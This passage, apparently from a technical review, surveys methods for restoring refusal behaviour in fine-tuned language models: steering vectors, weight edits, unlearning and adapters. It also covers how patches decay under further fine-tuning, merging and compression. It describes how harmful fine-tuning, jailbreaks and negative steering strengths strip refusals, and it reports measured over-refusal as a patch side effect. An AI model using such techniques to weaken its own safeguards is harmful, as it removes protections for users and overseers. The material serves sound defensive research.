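Reuse works only if fine-tuning leaves these directions mostly intact. Zhu and colleagues checked the most accurate head in Llama-3-8B and found that safe and unsafe responses still formed separate clusters after each kind of fine-tuning, and that the direction between the clusters stayed nearly the same. This fits the evidence from re-alignment that fine-tuning can suppress refusal without erasing it. Finding the directions took 2 to 10 minutes for each released model, and applying them to a derivative took less than 0.01 seconds.

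After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 70.0% of the requests in HEx-PHI, and SafetyLock reduced this to 3.3%. SafetyLock was less effective on the much larger Mistral-Large-2, where it cut attack success on AdvBench from 80.8% to 16.9%. On 500 everyday instructions, the share of normal responses fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but this is a mild test of over-refusal because everyday instructions rarely sound dangerous. SafetyLock also did better than most of the alternatives Zhu and colleagues tried.

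SafetyLock can also run without any steering software. Each head's push is constant, so its contribution to the attention block's output is constant too. A deployer can add up these contributions once and store the total in the model's bias terms:

bias' = bias + α × Σ Q(σθ)

Here Q is the matrix that carries a head's output into the residual stream. The result is a new model file that behaves exactly as if the deployer were steering it. A constant push is therefore no more selective when stored in the weights than when applied at run time. AlphaSteer acts only at run time, but it adapts to the input.

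### Steering for one purpose can weaken refusal

Many organisations steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as tone or format. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors for several personality traits and attitudes to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple jailbreaks. Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 when a jailbreak was added. Across all tests, the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

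A steering vector's purpose did not reliably predict its effect. Some vectors with no apparent link to safety made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even steering a model to answer in JSON, a common data format, made automated jailbreaks more successful. Deployers who steer for style should therefore repeat their safety tests afterwards.

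Comparing a new vector with the refusal direction can sometimes predict the danger. Li and colleagues tested this on six models. Under one of the jailbreaks, the cosine similarity between the two directions explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly a vector changed attack success in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest.

They then projected the refusal direction out of each vector. In the five larger models, this typically removed only 15% to 25% of the effect, when it should have removed most of it if the overlap were the main cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the part that was removed. Similarity to the refusal direction therefore seems more useful for predicting the effect than for explaining it.

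### Can anyone forecast the side effects?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied a much wider range of behaviour. They made a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative and detecting harmful intent. About 50 of these vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with each working vector at five strengths, using 96 prompts. Another model then scored every answer, about 128,000 per steered model, for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

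Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steering vector and untargeted behaviour showed a statistically significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides the intended one. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come merely from disturbing the model. Much of the change followed one pattern, in which answers became either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer.

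Similarity between steering vectors predicted little of their side effects. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several variants explained 23%. One reason is that the similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this.

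Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. This conflicts with the strong relationship that Li and colleagues reported. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict. But Li and colleagues used a small set of vectors and got their clearest results with a jailbreak added, whereas Ong and colleagues used many more vectors on a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests. A deployer should treat a vector that points strongly away from refusal as suspect, but a low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

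A better forecast is possible without steering the model at all. Ong and colleagues recorded activations while the model gave between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers. From these they learned a matrix T, which predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, and a vector p for each behaviour, which predicts its score from the later activations. The forecast for a steering vector v is

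predicted change = p · (Tv)

For the side effects predicted to be strongest, the predictions correctly indicated whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. They were less useful for estimating the size of the change. The predictions can help a deployer decide what to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

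### The same push on different models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three training methods on each, and then steered them towards refusal. Steering sharply reduced the Llama models' accuracy. The Llama model trained with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 35.5% to 16.5% on 200 MMLU questions at a steering strength of 5, and to zero at 10. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The Gemma models' accuracy hardly changed.

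Sheng and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with a constant push. Their Llama model kept most of its mathematical ability, while their Gemma model lost all of it. They used the developers' instruct models, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained their own from the base versions, and the layers and steering strengths probably differed too. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model will tolerate steering because another model in its family did.

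The choice of layer can also involve a tradeoff between safety and general accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared steering at the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most with steering at the layers that most affect whether the model refuses. In one Qwen model, the first method reduced attack success by 28.2 percentage points and the second by 10.8. But the first method also made Qwen's MMLU accuracy collapse, while the second kept it fairly stable.

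Steering a single attention head had little effect on attacks in one Gemma model and made a Llama model repeat itself. SafetyLock steers at least 24 heads, which may be why it avoids these problems. Nguyen and colleagues had more success in reducing over-refusal. Steering one Gemma model away from refusal reduced its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in attack success.

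### What the serving software must support

Steering requires software that can change the activations between layers. According to the documentation for steering-vectors, a Python library, a developer can do this by replacing each layer with a custom version, but that takes new code for every type of model. The library instead uses hooks, which are functions that the machine-learning framework PyTorch runs whenever a layer produces its output.

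Software built to serve many users quickly often can't steer activations. IBM Research said in a presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that vLLM, a popular serving engine, needs an extension to do so. *vLLM Hook v1* describes IBM's extension, which changes the activations at chosen layers. Each request can override the steering vector, layers, strength and method. The deployer can therefore steer only some users' requests, but it should stop users from setting these options themselves, because a negative strength would make the model less likely to refuse.

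Another extension, vLLM-Lens, accepts steering vectors with each request and works with LoRA adapters, according to PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*.

llama.cpp, a program for running models on anything from a laptop to a server, can apply a constant steering vector without an extension. Debian's manual for the llama.cpp server lists start-up options for a vector file, its strength and the range of layers. An example in the documentation that Debian distributes applies a vector at strength 0.8 to layers 10 to 31. The operator sets these options when the server starts, so they suit a vector meant for every request. CAST and AlphaSteer would probably need extra code.

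Very large models are harder to steer because their layers are often split across several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common open-source steering libraries don't yet support this arrangement at scale.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) timed several steering methods on two Gemma-2 models and found that fixed vectors added a negligible delay. Methods that use a neural network to calculate the change in activations were slower. One took 1.39 to 1.52 times as long to generate text. Another made the model take more than three times as long to read the prompt, but added no delay after that. AlphaSteer needs one extra matrix multiplication in each steered layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that matrix has about 17 million numbers, compared with 4,096 in a fixed vector.

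The choice of serving software can affect speed much more. The developers' announcement of *vLLM-Lens* reports that their extension ran about 20% slower than vLLM alone when it recorded the activations of one layer in a 30-billion-parameter model. It was still 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, which researchers often use for steering experiments. Those tests only involved reading activations, so changing them may affect speed differently.

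## Which methods do best when tested on the same models?

No method does best on every measure. If someone has already fine-tuned the model, a small weight edit is the safest first choice, because it restores some refusals and blocks fewer harmless requests than constant activation steering. When the damage is severe, unlearning (training a model to make harmful answers less probable) and retraining with safeguards restore more refusals than weight arithmetic, but researchers have measured their side effects less thoroughly. All this evidence comes from repairing safety drift, not inherited flaws.

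### Why papers can't be compared directly

Seth and colleagues count more than thirty repair methods. Researchers typically damage a model themselves, repair it with their own code and score it with a judge they chose. The damage can differ a great deal. Zhou and colleagues mixed 500 harmful examples into their training data, while Seth and colleagues used only harmless data. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) examined 24 recent methods for keeping fine-tuned models safe. The developers of over 60% of them had used a combination of datasets that no one else had.

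As a result, the same method can do well in one paper and poorly in another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that SafeLoRA left no harmful responses in a Llama-2-7B model, but Arazzi and colleagues found that it reduced attack success only from 71.4% to 53.7%. CSULoRA stopped nearly all attacks in its developers' tests, but in theirs it reduced attack success only from 54.1% to 43.6%. Both methods rely on one fixed set of safety directions, which worked poorly for these varied professional adapters.

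Automatic judges add a further source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four automatic judges with human ratings of how harmful 6,642 answers were. The answers came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Ordinary safety tests should be easier to judge, because the study kept only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the judges' accuracy also varied with the model and the attack, so a repair that changes how a model writes could change its score without changing its safety.

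Safety scores also vary by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in sampling the answers. If researchers run each method only once, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

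### Three patches on eight public derivatives

Han and Takahashi avoided part of this problem by testing several patches on derivatives that other people had published. They searched Hugging Face for well-documented models and chose a varied set by hand. Their main comparison covers eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including models for coding, cybersecurity and calling software functions, one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, and the original base model.

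They combined 15 public tests into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The scores measure safety on harmful requests, safety on requests for help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability. Before any patch, the eight models averaged 4.2 points below the instruct model across the four scores. On average, they scored 9.5 points lower on general ability, 4.9 lower on safety and 4.8 lower on cyber safety, but accepted slightly more harmless requests. The models varied widely, with the base model 15.5 points below the instruct model and a cybersecurity model 3.7 points above it.

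Han and Takahashi then applied three patches. SafetyLock steers attention heads with a constant offset, RESTA adds a safety vector, and their own Safety Direction Adapter amplifies the part of each layer's output that already lies along a safety direction. They made each patch once and reused it at a fixed strength on all eight models. The table shows the average change in points.

| Patch | Safety | Cyber safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability | Mean of the four |
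|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

In Han and Takahashi's tests, SafetyLock made the models safer but almost halved their acceptance of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 30.0 to 16.2. Its developers saw little of this side effect when they tested the method on everyday instructions.

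RESTA and the adapter have the same mean, but the adapter did better on safety, while RESTA was the only patch that made the models accept more harmless requests. An organisation whose users often ask legitimate questions about drugs or computer security might therefore prefer RESTA.

The adapter also had an advantage in this test. Han and Takahashi found its safety direction with about 60% of the prompts from each benchmark and tested all three patches on the other 40%. SafetyLock and RESTA relied on data that their developers had released, which was less similar to the test prompts. The adapter's zero in the general-ability column is weak evidence that it does no harm, because the eight models had little ability to lose. They averaged only 7.3 points on general ability before the patch, which is worse than guessing should achieve.

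Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, and the same fixed list of test prompts. The patches might perform differently with each model's usual settings. They would probably also do worse against attackers who revise their prompts after each refusal, which the study did not include.

### Where the adapter helped and where it didn't

The adapter lowered the mean score of three of the eight models. A coding model lost 2.0 points, a model tuned to follow instructions with step-by-step reasoning lost 1.8, and the cybersecurity model lost 1.1. None of the three had drifted far. Before patching, two scored above the instruct model, and the coding model was only 1.2 points below it. The four models that had drifted by at least 3.8 points gained between 4.1 and 6.5. Deployers should therefore measure drift before patching, because the adapter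 may lower the score of a model that has drifted little.

However, a model that has drifted far doesn't always gain much from the adapter. The most damaged of four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives was another coding model. It scored 13.8 points below the original, and the adapter improved it by 0.1. The Qwen derivatives also had a different problem from the Llama ones. On average they were about as safe as the original, but their acceptance of harmless requests had fallen by 20.1 points, which strengthening refusals can't repair.

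The adapter's results were weaker on larger models:

| Released model | Derivatives tested | Safety | Cyber safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

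The 8-billion-parameter derivatives had lost no safety on average, so the adapter had little to restore. The 27-billion-parameter derivatives did become safer, but the side effects outweighed the gain. Han and Takahashi doubled the adapter's strength for both larger models, which may explain some of the extra refusals. They ran SafetyLock and RESTA only on the smallest models, so the ranking of the three patches could differ at larger sizes.

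Some side effects depend on which harmless prompts one uses to find the safety direction. Han and Takahashi took theirs from tests of over-refusal and general ability. For two derivatives with poor results on harmless requests, they tried 2,427 everyday Alpaca instructions instead. In the step-by-step Llama model, the switch turned a 4.8-point drop in acceptance into a 1.2-point rise, and a 1.8-point drop in the mean into a 0.5-point rise. In a Qwen model whose maker had fine-tuned it on harmful data, it turned a 4.2-point drop in acceptance into a 4.5-point rise and increased the gain in the mean from 0.2 to 2.8 points, but reduced the safety gain from 4.6 to 1.6.

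This is surprising, because harmless prompts that sound dangerous ought to help separate real harm from apparent harm. Han and Takahashi suggest that subtracting such prompts moves the model away from its normal way of handling them. They tested the change on only two models, which they chose because the original version had done badly on them, so part of the improvement may be luck.

### Three judges who rarely agreed

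Han and Takahashi had three language models judge every answer and used the majority verdict. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 answers from patched models. Each judge chose between two labels, so they would all have agreed about 25% of the time by choosing at random.

The Qwen and Gemma judges agreed on 36.2% of answers, less than the 50% that coin tosses would have produced. They probably had opposite biases, with one much stricter than the other. The Llama judge's vote therefore usually decided the result.

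The choice of judge can change the conclusion. The table shows the adapter's average effect on safety, in points, as scored by the majority of judges and by each judge alone. The single-judge figures exclude three of the smaller derivatives.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −3.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
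| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +2.0 | −3.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −22.0 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The Llama-3.2-1B derivatives showed no safety gain according to two of the three judges. Only the largest models showed a gain according to all three.

Han and Takahashi also checked a sample of the majority verdicts with a fourth AI judge. It agreed with 95.4% of them on MMLU and 79.2% on HarmBench, but only 52.5% on CySecBench, one of the cyber-safety tests. The cyber-safety scores are therefore the least reliable. The researchers did not have people label the answers, and they treat the sizes of the changes as only a rough guide. The adapter's 2.6-point lead over RESTA on safety could easily be due to the judging.

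### False refusals in larger derivatives

SafetyLock's 13.8-point loss is harder to dismiss, and a comparison on larger models also found that constant steering causes over-refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, a paper by SPECTRA's developers, patched five public medical, legal and financial derivatives of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, gave each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, and measured how much its false-refusal rate rose.

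| Method | Average rise in false refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Constant steering | 94.0 |
| CAST (steering only when a test fires) | 61.9 |
| SafeMERGE (merging in a safe adapter) | 15.0 |
| ROSI (writing a refusal direction into the weights) | 7.5 |
| SPECTRA (the same kind of edit with a filter) | 0.2 |

The least selective method did worst and the most selective did best, as one would expect, but the sizes of the gaps are less believable. A deployer would never use a steering strength that made a model refuse nearly every ordinary request, so weaker steering would have made the comparison fairer. CAST's developers found that refusals rose by only about 2 points, also on Alpaca instructions. The SPECTRA researchers tuned their own method's strength for each model, and their comparison doesn't show how many harmful requests the other methods stopped.

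SPECTRA's benefits also varied between derivatives. It reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 66% to 1% on the financial version of Gemma, but only from 62% to 47% on the financial version of Llama-2.

### Arithmetic, retraining and unlearning compared

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that damages models in a standard way and then tests repairs on them. They fine-tuned four instruct models on up to five kinds of harmless data, always with one pass of LoRA training at the same settings, and measured the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives each model's rate at release and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

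| Model | Refusal rate at release | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. The subject of the training data doesn't reliably predict the damage, because the same code training barely affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals. How familiar the training answers are to the model may matter more. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on general questions and found that training on its own answers did far less damage than training on answers written by people.

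Seth and colleagues then compared three kinds of repair in four of these cases:

| Model and training data | After fine-tuning | Weight arithmetic | Retraining with safeguards | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

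Weight arithmetic did best when the damage was mild. It raised the refusal rate by about 20 points in all three Llama-3.1-8B cases, which brought the mathematics model above its rate at release but left the legal and code models below theirs. The gains were probably similar because the safety vector comes from the released model and a safer version of it, so it doesn't depend on how far a particular derivative has drifted. On the smaller Llama it added 54 points, but that model started at only 13.6%.

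Retraining with safeguards has an easier starting point because the deployer goes back to the released instruct model, instead of repairing the damaged one, and repeats the fine-tuning with a method that limits the loss of safety. For the smaller Llama, the released model refused 78.1% of harmful requests, and retraining only had to preserve that behaviour, whereas arithmetic and unlearning had to gain 64.5 points to get back to the same level. However, deployers can't retrain this way without the original fine-tuning data.

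Unlearning and arithmetic started from the same damaged models, so an easier start can't explain unlearning's better results on code. Unlearning directly trains the model to stop giving one set of answers, which are harmful, and to keep giving another set. But a refusal rate of 99.1%, compared with 78.1% at release, could mean that the model now refuses too readily. The comparison doesn't include over-refusal rates. Seth and colleagues have complete ability measurements only for the mathematics and legal models, so the side effects of unlearning are least certain in the two cases where it did best.

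Retraining with safeguards improved both safety and ability in the mathematics and legal models. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised scores by 8.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 10.1 on a test of professional law. SafeLoRA matched the gain on GSM8K, although it had done very badly on that benchmark in Wu and colleagues' tests.

The choice of method matters more for retraining than for weight arithmetic. Across eight combinations of model and data, the three best weight-arithmetic methods scored within 0.3 percentage points of one another. Several retraining methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not work across model families.

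Seth and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed, and they don't treat small differences between the leading methods as a ranking. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test attacks over several turns of conversation. They left out steering because it doesn't produce a repaired model file. A deployer choosing between steering and unlearning would therefore have to compare them on its own model.

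## Do these patches last?

A patch can stop working when the deployer changes the model again or moves to a new upstream release, when users find prompts that get around it, or when someone edits the weights. Later fine-tuning usually weakens a patch, although it can do much of the same damage to an unpatched model. Prompts written to defeat a patch succeed more often than ordinary harmful requests. It is less clear whether a patch survives compression. A deployer will probably have to remake its patch for each new release.

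### Why tampering matters less to a deployer

Researchers studying tamper resistance test whether a model stays safe when someone with its weights deliberately retrains it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have undone even the best ones within several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. Enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the effort needed to remove them.

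An upstream developer has good reason to worry about tampering, because anyone can download its model and it can't recall the copies. A self-hosting deployer's users can send prompts but can't change the weights. Someone who wants the model without the patch can download the original release, which is much easier than breaking into the deployer's servers to remove an adapter. The patch therefore doesn't need to resist tampering as long as only the deployer has the patched copy.

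That changes if the deployer publishes the patched model, installs it on customers' devices or lets customers fine-tune it. An employee or an intruder could also replace the patched file with the original, but ordinary file security protects against that better than tamper-resistant training would.

Tamper resistance could still help deployers by protecting a model's safeguards from their own fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can break safeguards, and deployers are the people most likely to fine-tune their own models.

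### Fine-tuning a repaired model

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, repaired a flaw in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned the models on harmless data. As released, both models often switch to an answer when the prompt contains a baseless hint for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". They repaired this with consistency training, which trains a LoRA adapter so that the model answers the same way with and without the hint.

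They compared four versions of the repair. BCT trains the model to write the same answer with the hint as without it. ACT trains the model's activations to match those it has without the hint, and AttCT does the same for attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted answer no more often than it would without the hint.

Gupta and colleagues then froze each repair adapter and trained a second adapter on top of it, using 2,000 ordinary instructions for 125 steps. They gave the unrepaired models the same training. The table shows how often a wrong hint misled each model on questions it answered correctly without the hint.

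| Model | Repair | Misled, before → after further training | Share of the repair's gain lost | Share lost beyond the unrepaired model's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 49.0% → 58.9% | | |
| | BCT | 11.6% → 18.5% | 18.7% | −7.9% |
| | ACT | 24.1% → 33.0% | 35.5% | −4.4% |
| | AttCT | 25.7% → 36.3% | 45.2% | 2.6% |
| | RMCT | 9.1% → 19.9% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% → 69.9% | | |
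| | BCT | 35.0% → 49.2% | 66.6% | −7.1% |
| | ACT | 23.6% → 43.4% | 61.9% | 16.2% |
| | AttCT | 27.4% → 42.7% | 54.3% | 2.6% |
| | RMCT | 4.2% → 19.2% | 29.4% | 1.2% |

The Gemma repairs lost between 19% and 45% of their gain, and the Llama repairs between 29% and 67%. Gupta and colleagues calculated these losses as

share lost = (repaired, after − repaired, before) / (unrepaired, before − repaired, before)

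For Gemma with ACT, that is 8.9 / 24.9, or about 36%. This figure is misleading on its own, because the extra training also made the unrepaired Gemma more suggestible, by 9.9 points. The repaired model was 24.9 points better than the unrepaired one before that training and 25.9 points better afterwards, so the repair kept its full effect.

The distinction affects what a deployer should do next. If the repair itself had failed, the deployer would need a sturdier one. If the new data makes any model more suggestible, a better remedy may be to change that data or mix in examples of resisting hints. Users get a worse model in both cases, so the deployer has to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning.

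The comparison with the unrepaired model depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or in odds. RMCT left Llama with a rate of only 4.2%, which then rose by 15 points, about as much as the unrepaired model's rate did. But the odds rose by a factor of nearly 6 for the repaired model, compared with about 1.9 for the unrepaired one. By that measure, RMCT, the most effective repair, also weakened the most.

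Some repairs also did worse on kinds of hint missing from their training data. On these, the Gemma repair made with ACT lost 42% of its gain beyond the unrepaired model's rise, and the one made with AttCT lost 50%, although both gains were small to begin with. So a deployer that retests a patch only on the examples used to make it could miss much of the loss.

One reason for the relapse may be that the repair training weakened the underlying mechanism without removing it, so later training could strengthen it again. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads that carry the hint to the answer. In the repaired models, resetting those heads to their values without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did in the original models.

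### Are repaired refusals more fragile?

Gupta and colleagues studied hints, but refusals may be easier to lose. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of Llama with extra refusal training, which is much like a patch applied in advance. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, one was safer than the released model given the same fine-tuning and the other was less safe, so the extra training gave no consistent protection.

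Guo and colleagues also showed that 10 safety examples could bring refusals back, but they measured the model straight after the repair, so their result doesn't show how long the refusals would last. If a few examples can restore refusals because the model never lost the underlying ability, a few harmless examples may be enough to suppress them again.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on a theory called elasticity, according to which further training makes a model spring back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. In this theory, every dataset a model has learned from exerts a pull:

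pull ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's divergence from it

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, while a patch may be built from a thousand prompts or even one, so the theory predicts that patches will be among the first things a model loses. It fits the general pattern of relapse, but it was developed to explain ordinary safety training. A patch that draws on abilities from pretraining might last longer than the theory predicts.

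The same paper suggests that training examples with large gradients, where the model's safe behaviour is furthest from the answer it is learning, speed up the reversion more than others. If so, a deployer could protect a patch by leaving these examples out of its training data. Guo and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned models on examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, on examples whose gradients conflicted little, and on random examples, and all three sets did comparable damage. But they selected examples by conflict with safety, not simply by gradient size, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

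### Five rounds of damage and repair

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* followed a model through repeated repairs. The researchers damaged four instruct models with harmful training data, then compared six fine-tuning methods for repairing two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3 train a small number of added parameters to imitate safe answers. DPO and ORPO train the model on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and ORPO also trains it to imitate the safer one. The repair data was either 950 examples from the public dataset safe-rlhf, covering 19 kinds of harm, or 500 from another, hh-rlhf, covering 10.

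Each model answered 1,900 harmful questions, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was safe. Their verdicts matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers. The released Llama gave unsafe answers to 35% of the questions, and damaged versions did so for up to 76%.

Repair was usually partial. DPO restored the most safety, except in models damaged through LoRA or QLoRA, but it lowered Llama's scores the most on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. The researchers think imitation teaches a model the wording of the safe answers in the training set, while DPO teaches it to prefer the safer of two answers, which carries over better to new prompts.

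The choice of repair data also mattered. With hh-rlhf, the four imitation methods lowered the share of unsafe answers by at most 20 percentage points in the Llama models with the most common kinds of damage. One LoRA repair with this data also cut a model's average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8, which the researchers attribute mainly to the model becoming worse at following instructions, such as using the required answer format.

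Some models got worse because they were repaired unnecessarily. Gemma gave unsafe answers to only 2% of questions at release, and five of the six attempts to damage it had limited success. Repairing these largely intact models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. Similarly, Han and Takahashi's adapter lowered the overall scores of derivatives that had drifted little.

The researchers then put Llama through five rounds of damage and repair, using ORPO for the repairs. With safe-rlhf, each repair removed much of the damage, but the repaired model became less safe from round to round. The damage also became less severe, so the damaged and repaired models grew more alike. General ability declined modestly. With hh-rlhf, the first repair reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the rate settled at about 77%, and neither damage nor repair changed it much.

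In a third version, the researchers repaired the model with the same questions that had damaged it, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers. This was the most effective repair, but it too became weaker over the rounds, so training on the reversed data didn't fully undo the original training.

A likely reason is that each repair adds a new change to the weights without subtracting the old one. The researchers merged every adapter into the model before starting the next step, so after five rounds the weights were

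W(5) = W(0) + (D(1) + R(1)) + … + (D(5) + R(5))

where D is the change from each round of damage and R the change from each repair. The model returns to its original weights only if every R exactly cancels its D, and the training never asks for that. It asks only for safer answers. In the earlier two-weight example, where the first weight controls refusals, suppose the damage is (−2, 1) and the repair is (2, 0). Refusals return to normal, but the second weight is off by 1. If every round leaves the same remainder, the second weight will be off by 5 at the end.

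A deployer that fine-tunes and patches its model each quarter would see a similar decline, though probably a milder one, because its data would rarely be harmful. It could avoid the build-up by starting each update from the released weights, fine-tuning on all its data at once and patching the result. The five-round test covers only one model and didn't use DPO, which had been the stronger repair method, so a better repair might slow the decline.

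### Merging and stacking adapters

A deployer that has tested an adapter may merge it into the weights so that the model runs faster, but rounding during the merge can erase small updates. With exact arithmetic, the merged weights W + BA would give the same output as applying W and BA separately and adding the results. Many models, however, store their weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1.

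Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of merging on 51 trained adapters. They decided in advance to accept a merge if the merged and unmerged models agreed on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and none of three main results moved by more than two percentage points. Only three adapters passed. Most of the differences were small, but merging noticeably weakened RMCT, whose update consists of many tiny changes. On Gemma, the merged model followed the trained hint 3.3 points more often and other hints 5.9 points more often. A deployer should therefore run its final safety tests on the merged file if that is what its users will get.

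Stacking a second adapter on a patch creates a different problem. The model then runs with

W' = W + B(1)A(1) + B(2)A(2)

The second adapter leaves the patch, B(1)A(1), unchanged, but it changes the activations that reach the patch in later layers and can also push the output in the opposite direction. The fine-tuning test by Gupta and colleagues also tested stacking, because the repair adapter stayed frozen while the second one was trained, and the repaired models still became more suggestible.

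Li and colleagues used a different order with TRACE, attaching a finished safety adapter to models that other training had already damaged. This suggests that a deployer that expects to fine-tune often could remove the patch, fine-tune the model and then reattach the patch, so that the new training couldn't learn to counteract it. This is an inference from how the two experiments worked, since neither compared the two orders.

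Combining two safety patches can also fail, as Arif and colleagues found when they averaged a toxicity prefix with a gender-bias prefix. Casper and colleagues list merging whole models among the changes known to weaken safety. They noted in March 2026 that researchers had not yet tested merging adversarially against tamper-resistant methods.

### Compression

Many deployers compress a model before running it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This saves memory but rounds the weights much more coarsely than bf16 does.

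Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured how much compression reduces a model's safety. The released Llama-2-7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its attack success rate after compression with four common methods, and after the researchers' own repair.

| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
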